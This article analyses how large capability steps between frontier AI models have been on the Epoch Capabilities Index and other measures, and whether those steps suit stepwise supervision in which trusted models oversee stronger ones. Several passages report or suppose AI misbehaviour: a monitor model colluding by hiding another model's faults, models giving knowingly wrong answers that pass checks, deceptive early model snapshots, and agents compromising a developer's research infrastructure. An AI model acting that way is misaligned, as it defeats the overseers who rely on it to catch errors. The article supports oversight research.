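# How large capability steps between frontier AI models have been, and whether they suit stepwise AI-assisted supervision

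## Why does it matter how much stronger each new AI model is?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest measured capability when it is released. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a handful of other companies release new ones every few weeks or months. A capability step is the difference in measured capability between a new model and a specified predecessor. The size of these steps matters for safety because some of these companies plan to use each model they trust to help supervise a stronger one. This works only if the capability gap between the two models is small enough, and past releases give some idea of how likely that is.

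### The oversight problem

Alignment means getting a model to do what people intend. Much of the work is judging a model's outputs and training it on those judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. This works only to the extent that people understand the answers they are comparing.

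*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where a training signal can come from. A computer can score a game of Go automatically, and a person can label an image. But no single person can understand enough of an economy, or of a large computer network, to judge how well an AI system manages it. Results over several years might show how well the system did, but a model learns very slowly from feedback that takes years to arrive. Developers therefore tend to use a substitute they can measure, such as how satisfied users say they are. A system trained hard on that measure may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

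Supervising an AI model gets harder as the capability gap grows. This gap is the difference in ability between the model and its overseer (the human, model or combination of the two that judges its work). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, gives the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long, which would take even expert lawyers a very long time to verify. More time helps much less with the paper's other example, a move by the company's Go-playing program, AlphaGo, because a human player may study the move at length and still not know whether it is good. A model could also give a confident answer that it knows to be wrong but that passes every check the human overseers make.

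For now, people can mostly follow what models do. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, calls this working "on easy mode" in *Alignment is not solved*, an essay he wrote after the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Once people no longer understand a model's actions, he expects alignment work to feel like improving a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives an example of such actions, in which models write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to understand.

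### Stepwise supervision

Stepwise supervision is a way to keep overseers able to check AI models as the models get stronger. People align model 1 while they can still check its work themselves. Once they trust model 1, it helps them judge model 2 by reading model 2's outputs, pointing out flaws and looking for signs of deception. They use these judgments to train model 2. If model 2 passes its tests, it helps with model 3, and so on. People stay involved throughout, but the models do more and more of the checking.

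Such help can work because finding an error is often much harder than confirming one. In the contract example, a second model finds the few lines that contain a flaw, and a lawyer needs to read only those lines. But if model 1 has a hidden fault, its bad judgments go into the training of model 2, so mistakes can pass up the chain too. Shah and colleagues also warn of collusion, in which a misaligned monitor deliberately fails to report the bad behaviour of the model it watches. A perhaps likelier problem, raised in a reader's comment under *Alignment is not solved*, is that closely related models tend to make the same mistakes, so they lack the independence that lets human scientists correct one another.

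Paul Christiano developed an early version of the idea under the name iterated amplification. In the 2018 paper, a human expert H works with several copies of a model X. To answer a question, H asks X a series of easier subquestions and combines the answers. X then learns to predict the team's answers. At the start X answers at random, so H gets no useful help, and X learns to copy H's simplest answers. X can then help the team answer slightly harder questions, X learns those answers too, and the cycle repeats. At every point the team is only "modestly smarter" than X alone. If all goes well, X ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of H.

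Iterated amplification therefore has small steps built in, and the overseer is always a little ahead of the model. Frontier training doesn't guarantee this, because a new model comes out of a large training run and the trusted model that helps to judge it may be weaker by an unknown margin. In their 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues used five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a graph, and replaced the human with a hand-written algorithm. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained directly on the correct answers, which was the aim. As they acknowledge, the experiments do not show whether people can break up messy real tasks in the same way. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a variant with an added safeguard, in which the team of human and model also inspects the model being trained whenever that model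 changes.

OpenAI turned the general idea into a company programme in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Leike, then the company's head of alignment, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The team had a four-year deadline and 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. Its premise was that people "won't be able to reliably supervise" AI systems much smarter than themselves. The team therefore planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then run it at enormous scale to "iteratively align superintelligence". To align that first researcher, the team would use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems and would automate the search for bad behaviour. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to check whether its tests detected them. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

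### Which developers still rely on the idea

The team no longer exists, but Pachocki, OpenAI's current chief scientist, still supports the idea. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he wants to direct increasingly automated research at alignment and to "iteratively build up safety cases for more capable AIs". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. OpenAI says it already has a research "intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also says it cannot assume that alignment will keep pace with capability. Fortune (2026) reported that many safety experts fear this approach, in which AI builds the next generation of AI.

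Leike's plan at Anthropic is close to the one he co-led at OpenAI. He thinks researchers need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well, but they don't need to align superintelligence themselves. Since alignment research is their own field, they should be able to understand a human-level model's work in it.

Anthropic is already trying out parts of this. In August 2026 it reported that Claude had found fixes for ten alignment failures, and that the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones Claude had used to develop them, though size is not a direct measure of ability. These tasks were fairly safe to automate because an objective benchmark showed whether a fix worked. Anthropic cites a warning by Bowkis and colleagues that in harder cases, flawed human judgment could let an automated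 researcher's errors pass undetected. Those cases include much of the supervision the plan will eventually need.

Google DeepMind relies less on this idea. Shah and colleagues want AI systems to help with oversight, mainly through debate, in which two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. But they treat automating alignment research as a way to speed up the work, not as the primary aim.

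### Three conditions on the record

Stepwise supervision works only if AI progress meets three conditions. The most obvious is that each capability gap must be small enough for the overseer to handle, though experiments so far give only partial evidence on how small that is. Shah and colleagues give no number, but they describe the sudden improvements they could accept. A model should not go from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in a single jump. Sudden gains should be rare enough that developers can deal with each one. They should also stay within a narrow skill, since a model that is still weak elsewhere will probably get stuck on most real tasks.

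They assume that capability rises fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort, which they call approximate continuity. This could hold even if progress became extremely fast in calendar time. Researchers disagree about whether growth will stay gradual even in that sense. Leike expects a "pretty continuous" path to the automated alignment researcher, while Pachocki thinks the next few years are likely to bring more jumps at least as large as the recent ones.

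Each step must also leave enough time to check the new model before the next one arrives. The research group Epoch AI has tracked how long each top model led its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of model ability estimated from many benchmarks. GPT-4 led the longest, for roughly a year from March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. A single company's releases can be even closer together. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026 and the stronger Claude Fable 5 twelve days later, on 9 June.

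Companies test models before release, so the time for checking is not limited to the twelve days between releases. But if Anthropic had wanted to use Opus 4.8 to oversee Fable 5, it would have had very little experience of Opus 4.8 in public use. Shah and colleagues propose handling a shortage of time by giving AI more of the safety work, so that more gets done each week. That may well be the only option if progress speeds up a lot, but it makes the result depend even more on whether the trusted model is trustworthy.

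Finally, people must notice a large step before they rely on the new model. OpenAI partly succeeded at this in 2026. On 7 August, preliminary evidence suggested that its Astra model might have "critical" cyber capabilities under the company's safety framework, and OpenAI restricted work on Astra to higher-security research environments. But less than three weeks earlier, it had shut down a service used in training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Developers start to depend on a model, or at least expose their own systems to it, well before its public release, so checks at release may come too late.

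Noticing may also be getting harder. Pachocki writes that as models pass humans in more respects, it is becoming "increasingly difficult to understand exactly how capable" they are. Shah and colleagues rely partly on users to discover abilities the developer missed, which is useful but happens only after release.

### Four meanings of "generation"

Stepwise supervision can be described as each generation of models overseeing the next. The word "generation" can mean a new version number, a new record holder from any developer, a developer's own next model, or a later checkpoint (a saved copy of a model partway through training) from the same training run. The size of the step depends greatly on which meaning is used. Claude Fable 5, which has an ECI score of 162.5 in Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, illustrates the first three meanings. The same dataset has no scores for checkpoints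 within a single run, so the last row of the table uses the closest substitute available, two dated versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Meaning of "generation" | Models compared | Days between releases | Step in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version number | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Fable 5 | 383 | 19.5 |
| New record holder from any developer | GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 0.8 |
| Developer's own next model | Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 | 12 | 4.8 |
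| Later checkpoint (stand-in) | GPT-4o of May 2024 and of November 2024 | 191 | 0.6 |

The highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the step from one version number to the next equals more than sixteen months of progress, while the step from the previous record holder equals about three weeks. The smaller step is well within the margin of error. In the data Epoch AI published in August, Fable 5 scored slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro, so it did not set a record.

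For stepwise supervision, the most relevant comparison is usually between consecutive models from the same developer, because a company knows its own previous model best and has full access to it. This comparison can still understate the gap, because the newest model the company trusts may be older than its previous one. If Anthropic had trusted nothing newer than Claude Opus 4.7 when it needed an overseer for Fable 5, the step would have been about 6.5 points instead of 4.8. Version numbers are a poor guide to the size of a step because companies can choose them freely.

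Checkpoints could make the steps smaller because a developer can stop and test a model several times during training. These tests can reveal problems that are less severe in the released model. Leike says that early snapshots of Claude Opus 4 had record rates of deception, and that Anthropic dealt with most of it before release.

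## In what units can a capability step be measured?

The simplest unit is a percentage point on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with known answers. A model's score is the share of tasks it gets right. For several years the usual benchmark for language models was MMLU, a multiple-choice test from 2020 on dozens of academic subjects. The newsletter Understanding AI gives scores of 32.4% for GPT-2, 43.9% for GPT-3, 86.4% for GPT-4 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1, which came out in 2025. By this measure, OpenAI's progress almost stopped after GPT-4.

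In fact the models had nearly reached the top of the test. Around 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a model cannot score much more than 93% through capability alone. The test also has a floor of 25%, the score from random guessing. On new, harder benchmarks, the floor is usually the first problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which the original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0%, although GPT-2 was much more capable.

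### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

People who design exams have the same problem, and many of them use a logistic model to deal with it. The model gives the probability p that a test taker answers a question correctly:

p = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ (theta) is the ability of the test taker, and b is the difficulty of the question on the same scale. The discrimination, a, sets how sharply the chance of success, p, rises as ability passes difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, p is 50%.

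If a = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has a 50% chance of success, and gaining one unit of ability raises that chance to 73%. For a model that starts three units above the difficulty, the same gain raises the chance from 95% to 98%. One unit of ability can therefore add 23 percentage points or only 3, but it always multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, from 1:1 to 2.7:1 in the first case and from 20:1 to 55:1 in the second.

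In raw MMLU scores, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1 was only a third as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 (3.8 points against 11.5). The two are closer under the logistic model with a = 1, at about 0.8 and 1.1 units, if the scores are first rescaled so that pure guessing counts as 0% and the highest achievable score as 100%. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) rescales scores this way for one of its own indices. Like any measurement near the top of a benchmark, the figure of 0.8 depends heavily on the share of faulty questions, and it would be about 0.4 if MMLU had none.

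### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

A single benchmark can only separate models over a limited range of ability. The ECI covers a wider range by linking many benchmarks through the models tested on more than one of them.

Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a = 1. Model A scores 50% on the easy test and about 2% on the hard one, while model C scores 98% and 50%. Neither test alone gives a good estimate of the distance between A and C, because on each test one of them scores close to the floor or ceiling. Model B scores 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one, so its ability is two units above the easy test's difficulty and two units below the hard test's. The hard test is therefore four units harder. A's ability equals the easy test's difficulty and C's equals the hard test's, so C is four units more capable than A.

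Ho and colleagues do this for all models and benchmarks at once. They use the same equation, but replace a model's chance of getting one question right with its average score on a whole benchmark. Their data had 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to link one benchmark to another.

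The fitting program starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every discrimination at 1. It then adjusts them all together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the actual ones, with a mild penalty on extreme values. The program uses no information about when a model came out or how much computing power went into it, so Ho and colleagues found the index's steady rise over time rather than assuming it.

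The fit does not determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving every discrimination. The paper therefore sets the difficulty of the commonsense test WinoGrande to 0 and its discrimination to 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The public ECI uses more convenient numbers, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

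Those 20 points equal 0.84 of the original units. A 20-point gain would raise a model's score on WinoGrande from 50% to 70%. On a benchmark with three times the discrimination, the same gain would raise it from 50% to about 93%. The scale's zero is arbitrary, like that of Celsius, so it makes no sense to call GPT-5 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The scale has stayed fairly stable as Epoch AI has added new data. GPT-4's score from the 2025 paper converts to about 125, and Epoch AI had it at 126.2 in September 2026. But small changes are common. Gemini 3 Pro has 154.0 points in the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and 153.1 in the September 2026 data. A step of less than a point can therefore appear or disappear when Epoch AI updates the index.

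Epoch AI also gives a 90% interval for every score except those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which are 130 and 150 by definition. Fable 5's interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8, and GPT-4's from 120.8 to 130.1. The intervals cover uncertainty about a model's place on the scale, but not the larger doubt about whether the benchmarks measure the right things. Ho and colleagues think their set of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and they note that benchmarks often lack realism.

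A single number also hides differences in what models are good at. On average, the index accounts for 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71% on those with more than 25. Claude models tend to do better than the index predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several do worse than it predicts on GeoBench, which uses images. If Epoch AI added more coding benchmarks to the index, Claude's index scores would probably rise even if the models didn't change.

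### Months ahead of trend

Index points mean little to most people, so it helps to convert them into time. At the recent rate of about 14 ECI points a year, a 7-point step is six months of progress. A step of that size would be surprising if the previous model came out last month, but not if it came out six months ago.

Months ahead of trend measures that surprise. The calculation starts with a line through the frontier models that came out before the new one. Extending the line gives the date on which it reaches the new model's score, and the time from the model's release to that date is how far ahead of trend it is. As a formula:

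months ahead = 12 × (score − trend value at release) ÷ (trend rise per year)

If the previous model was exactly on the trend line and the 7-point step came one month later, the new model is five months ahead of trend. For stepwise supervision, the whole step determines how far an overseer falls behind, and the months ahead of trend measure how much of that gap a developer could not have expected from past progress.

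The number of months depends on the trend line used. For models without reasoning training, Epoch AI finds a trend of only 6 points a year, and at that rate a 7-point step is fourteen months of progress. The new model has to be left out of the fit, since including it pulls the line upwards and makes the model look less unusual. Uncertainty in the scores also makes the number of months uncertain. The 4.8-point step from Claude Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 equals about four months of progress, with a 90% interval of about one to seven months if the errors in the two scores are independent. They probably aren't, because misjudging a benchmark's difficulty shifts the scores of all models tested on it.

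Ho and colleagues tested how quickly their method would detect a change in the trend, using simulated data in which progress suddenly doubled in speed. With moderate noise, it detected the change within two to three months. But in simulations where nothing had changed, it gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average. They suggest using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, which seems reasonable.

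AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop, used a similar method in an earlier project on the history of technology. Its researchers collected long-run data on measures such as ship size, bridge span and explosive power. For each new record, they calculated how many years of progress at the previous rate it represented. They looked for jumps of more than ten years, and singled out those of more than a hundred. They found that the same event can be an enormous jump on one measure and not on another. The first nuclear weapons represented thousands of years of past progress in energy per kilogram of explosive, but the researchers found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

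AI Impacts' thresholds are too large to be useful for frontier models. At 14 points a year, a ten-year jump on the ECI would be 140 points, nearly four times the rise from GPT-4 to Fable 5. A model could make a much smaller jump and still be much too strong for its overseer. Months are a better unit because the trend is steep and the record is short.

### Text prediction as a yardstick

Researchers can also measure a model by how well it predicts text. Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. In the second stage, which is mostly reinforcement learning, it learns to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. Pretraining loss measures only the result of the first stage. It is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gives to the tokens that actually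 come next in text it has not seen. A lower loss means better prediction.

Perplexity is the same measure in another form, since its logarithm is the loss. A perplexity of 4 means the model predicts the next token as well as someone who has narrowed it down to four equally likely options.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Companies would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and none would cross a limit until it had reached a certain milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Pachocki argues that perplexity has remained a reliable measure of raw capability while benchmarks go out of date within months, according to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026). *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*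 (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also want limits, with safeguards before each step up. Such limits would in effect let companies choose the size of a step.

OpenAI published figures to support the idea. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a more recent model that started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.7.

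*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The figures cover 13 models, all tested on code from OpenAI's codebase that OpenAI had kept out of training.

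Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in perplexity. The same two models are 27 points apart on the ECI, which is nearly two years of progress at the recent rate. Anyone who measured steps in perplexity would conclude that very little happened between 2023 and 2025 and that the large steps all came in 2026, whereas the frontier rose throughout on the ECI.

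Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan thinks loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, mainly because pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which produced much of the progress in those years.

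oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the reply, gives some of the numbers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its successors, 3.6 and 3.7, had nearly the same loss, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. The mismatch is even clearer in OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | AECI (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
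| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but score 15.5 points apart. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores 12 points below o3. An overseer as strong as GPT-4o would face a large gap in supervising o1, but that step would count as zero under a limit based on loss.

Anthropic also objects that, under such a limit, companies could change the measured loss by adjusting the training mix or the test format. It adds that a limit would push them to focus more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous than pretraining. And since each company measures loss with its own code, outsiders can compare only how fast two companies' losses fall, not the values themselves. OpenAI's graph of its own history may have a similar flaw. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that it doesn't correct for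 a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the graph's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he notes that OpenAI admits it used little test text.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. At a fixed perplexity, the ECI scores of open-weight reasoning models rose 52% as fast as those of the best such models overall (95% interval: 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it is, particularly if a limit led companies to concentrate on everything except pretraining.

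Perplexity still seems worth publishing because it can show a change in pretraining before reinforcement learning has turned that change into skills. But it measures only one contributor to a capability step.

### Are equal steps on a scale really equal?

Every unit so far assumes something about what counts as the same amount of progress. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability justifies such an assumption, because none is an interval scale, on which equal differences stand for equal amounts. Celsius is an interval scale, so going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase in temperature as going from 20 to 30. Lewis thinks that without such a scale for AI, nobody can say how large a step in capability is.

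He distinguishes between a measurement, the thing it measures, and what people care about. If Alice gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and Bob gets 4, Alice is probably better at maths. This conclusion requires only a loose connection between the test and mathematical ability. Concluding that Alice is 50% better would require a connection almost as strict as a law of nature. Sprint times have such a connection to speed, because a runner's time over 100 metres is very nearly what people mean by how fast the runner is. Speed also helps in football, but a player who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at the game.

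The ECI gets its intervals from the logistic curve, and a straight line between 0% and 100% would give different ones. On the logistic curve, going from 95% to 98% is as large a gain in ability as going from 50% to 73%. On the straight line, it is about an eighth as large. It is hard to tell from the data which is right. Lewis points out that the two versions fitted the benchmark scores about equally well when Ho and colleagues tried both.

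He considers this a fairly minor problem, because changing the curve alters individual steps but leaves the broad trend in place. He worries more that the statistical model uses a curve of the same shape for every benchmark, shifted and stretched to fit. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the AI models. A stricter version of the statistical model, in which all benchmarks have the same discrimination, does give real intervals, but they are intervals in the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, and people want to know about more than benchmark performance.

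Benchmarks also change along with the models, because researchers design new ones to separate the models of the day. A benchmark that separates them sharply can make steady progress look faster. Lewis finds that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have about 1.5 times the discrimination of earlier ones, though he says his evidence is far from conclusive. The ECI estimates discrimination separately for each benchmark to correct for these differences, but the correction relies on the assumption about the shape of the curve.

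How large the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 looks depends on the unit. Lewis gives a rise from 293 to 719 minutes in the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. In minutes, this step was larger than all earlier progress in AI combined. On the ECI, the same step was 5 points, or about four months of progress.

People's impressions don't settle how large a step is either. The index put the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at possibly twice the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but many people had found the later step less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable, or that sparse data made the earlier scores unreliable. Lewis argues that the intervals come from the modelling assumptions, so there was no reason to expect them to match people's impressions.

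Lewis seems right that nobody has shown these intervals to be equal. Anyone who claims that one step was twice as large as another, or that progress is linear, therefore needs to name the scale. But his argument is less of a problem for the practical questions about supervision than it might seem.

### What holds on any scale

One way to test a claim is to stretch or squeeze the scale without changing the order of the models, then see whether the claim is still true.

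Rankings pass the test if the scores are far enough apart and the mix of benchmarks stays the same. Some comparisons between steps also pass. The step from Claude Opus 4 to Fable 5 is larger on any such scale than the step from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, because the longer step includes the shorter one. Comparisons between steps in different parts of the scale, such as one in 2023 and one in 2026, fail the test.

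Elapsed time also passes this test if it is calculated from actual release dates. In the September 2026 data, the first model to score higher than Opus 4.8 was GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. Fable 5 came out on 9 June. The frontier therefore took about three months to get from just above Opus 4.8's level to Fable 5's, and stretching the scale doesn't change those dates. Dividing the step by the trend gave a similar figure, about four months.

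Months ahead of trend is a slightly less reliable unit. It compares a model's release date with the date on which the trend line would have reached the same score, and that second date depends on the scale used, because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on another. The choice of scale matters little for a model that is a few months ahead, because the line doesn't have to extend far beyond the data, but it matters a lot for forecasts several years out.

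Success on a fixed task is the most robust unit. An overseer that catches 95% of the serious errors in a set of 10,000 flawed outputs misses 500, and one that catches 98% misses 200. These figures don't depend on how general ability is scaled, although they apply only to that kind of error. Google DeepMind's condition that a model should not go from failing at a task to doing it reliably in one jump also concerns success on particular tasks, so Lewis's argument doesn't undermine it.

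Lewis similarly recommends replacing broad questions about capability with specific ones wherever possible. For stepwise supervision, the specific question is how many of the new model's errors the old model catches. We can't infer that number from a 5-point step on the ECI without experiments that measure both the capability gap and the overseer's success.

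## How large have the steps been on combined benchmarks?

The simplest way to count steps is from one ECI record to the next. In Epoch AI's scores from 1 September 2026, 18 models from GPT-4 onwards had the highest score of any model available when they came out. The table gives each one's lead over the previous record holder, calculated from unrounded scores. Two of the scores have no interval because they define the scale.

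| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval | Step | Days since last record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 | – | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 Feb 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 | 0.3 | 352 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 Apr 2024 | 127.6 | 123.0–128.8 | 1.1 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 | 1.2 | 34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 Jun 2024 | 130.0 | fixed | 1.2 | 38 |
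| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 | 6.6 | 84 |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 | 6.0 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 | 2.0 | 104 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 | 2.4 | 16 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.5 | 146.0–151.3 | 0.5 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.0 | fixed | 2.5 | 58 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.3 | 148.9–152.5 | 0.3 | 61 |
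| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 | 2.8 | 42 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 | 2.0 | 23 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.2 | 153.7–159.7 | 1.2 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 | 2.3 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | 3.2 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 0.8 | 47 |

The average step was 2.1 points, and 14 of the 17 steps were under 3 points. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a typical new record holder could complete tasks about a third longer than those the previous record holder could complete.

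The two largest steps were consecutive and came with OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1. Together they raised the record by 12.7 points in six months, about a third of the total rise since GPT-4. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models starts at o1-mini, so it leaves out the largest step, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-mini. The 12 steps on that line average 2.2 points, and the largest of them is 6.0.

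### Which steps are larger than the uncertainty?

Since o1, the 90% intervals have been roughly 3 to 6 points wide, which is more than most of the steps. Taken individually, only the two large steps of 2024 are clearly larger than the measurement error. o1-mini's entire interval lies above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, and o1's entire interval lies above o1-mini's score. The next clearest step is Gemini 3 Pro's 2.8-point lead over GPT-5 Pro, which has a margin of error of about 2.8 points if the errors in the two scores are independent.

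Some of the small steps may not be real improvements. If two models are equally capable, random error gives the later one an even chance of scoring higher and setting a record. Epoch AI counts any increase, however small, as a change of leader, and finds that a lead typically lasts about seven weeks. It notes that several leads would be longer if only statistically significant changes counted.

A stricter count includes a new record only if the model's whole interval lies above that of the last model counted. Starting from o1-mini, this leaves five of the 12 new records: o1, o3, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. They came 96 to 120 days apart, and the steps between them ranged from 2.9 to 6.0 points, averaging 4.4. GPT-5 meets this standard a little too easily because its score is fixed at 150, but that doesn't change the general picture.

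It therefore takes about three and a half months of progress for the index to show a clear improvement. Models have certainly improved over longer periods, since Fable 5 is 26 points above o1-mini. But a developer that compares its new model with one released six weeks earlier often won't be able to tell from the index whether the new model is more capable, or by how much.

### Steps between a developer's own models

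When Gemini 3 Pro came out, it beat the existing record by 2.8 points and Google's previous best model, the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 7.2 points. OpenAI held that record, so the 7.2-point step is the relevant one for stepwise supervision.

The next table counts only a developer's own bests, meaning models that scored higher than everything the same company had released before.

| Developer | First and last model counted | New bests | Average step | Largest step |
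|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro | 13 | 2.7 | 7.6 (to o1-mini) |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus to Claude Fable 5 | 11 | 3.3 | 7.5 (to Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3.7 Flash | 8 | 3.7 | 8.4 (to Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Any developer | GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 | 17 | 2.1 | 6.6 (to o1-mini) |

OpenAI's average is closest to the overall average because OpenAI set most of the records. The largest step at each of the three companies was about 8 points, or roughly seven months of progress at the recent rate. Two of those three steps came with the company's first reasoning model.

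Steps between the best-known models are larger again, because they skip the releases in between:

| Models compared | Months between releases | Step in ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 14 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o to o1 | 7 | 13.9 |
| o1 to GPT-5 | 8 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | 9 | 8.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4 | 15 | 16.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 | 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 5 | 8 | 11.6 |

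All of these except GPT-4 to GPT-4o are well outside the margin of error. GPT-4o scored barely higher than GPT-4, which came out fourteen months earlier, but seven months later o1 scored almost 14 points higher than GPT-4o. Anthropic released three Opus models between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5, which split what would have been a single step of 11.6 points into steps of about 5, 1, 2 and 4 points.

The gap relevant to stepwise supervision depends on how quickly a company comes to trust a new model. If it is willing to use each new best model as an overseer immediately, the typical gap has been about 3 points. If it waits half a year or more, the gap is closer to those in the second table.

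### GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

The measured size of the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which many people remember as huge, depends on which version of GPT-3.5 Turbo is used. In the September 2026 scores, GPT-4 is 13.2 points above the version from June 2023, three months after GPT-4 came out. It is only 8.0 points above the version from November 2023.

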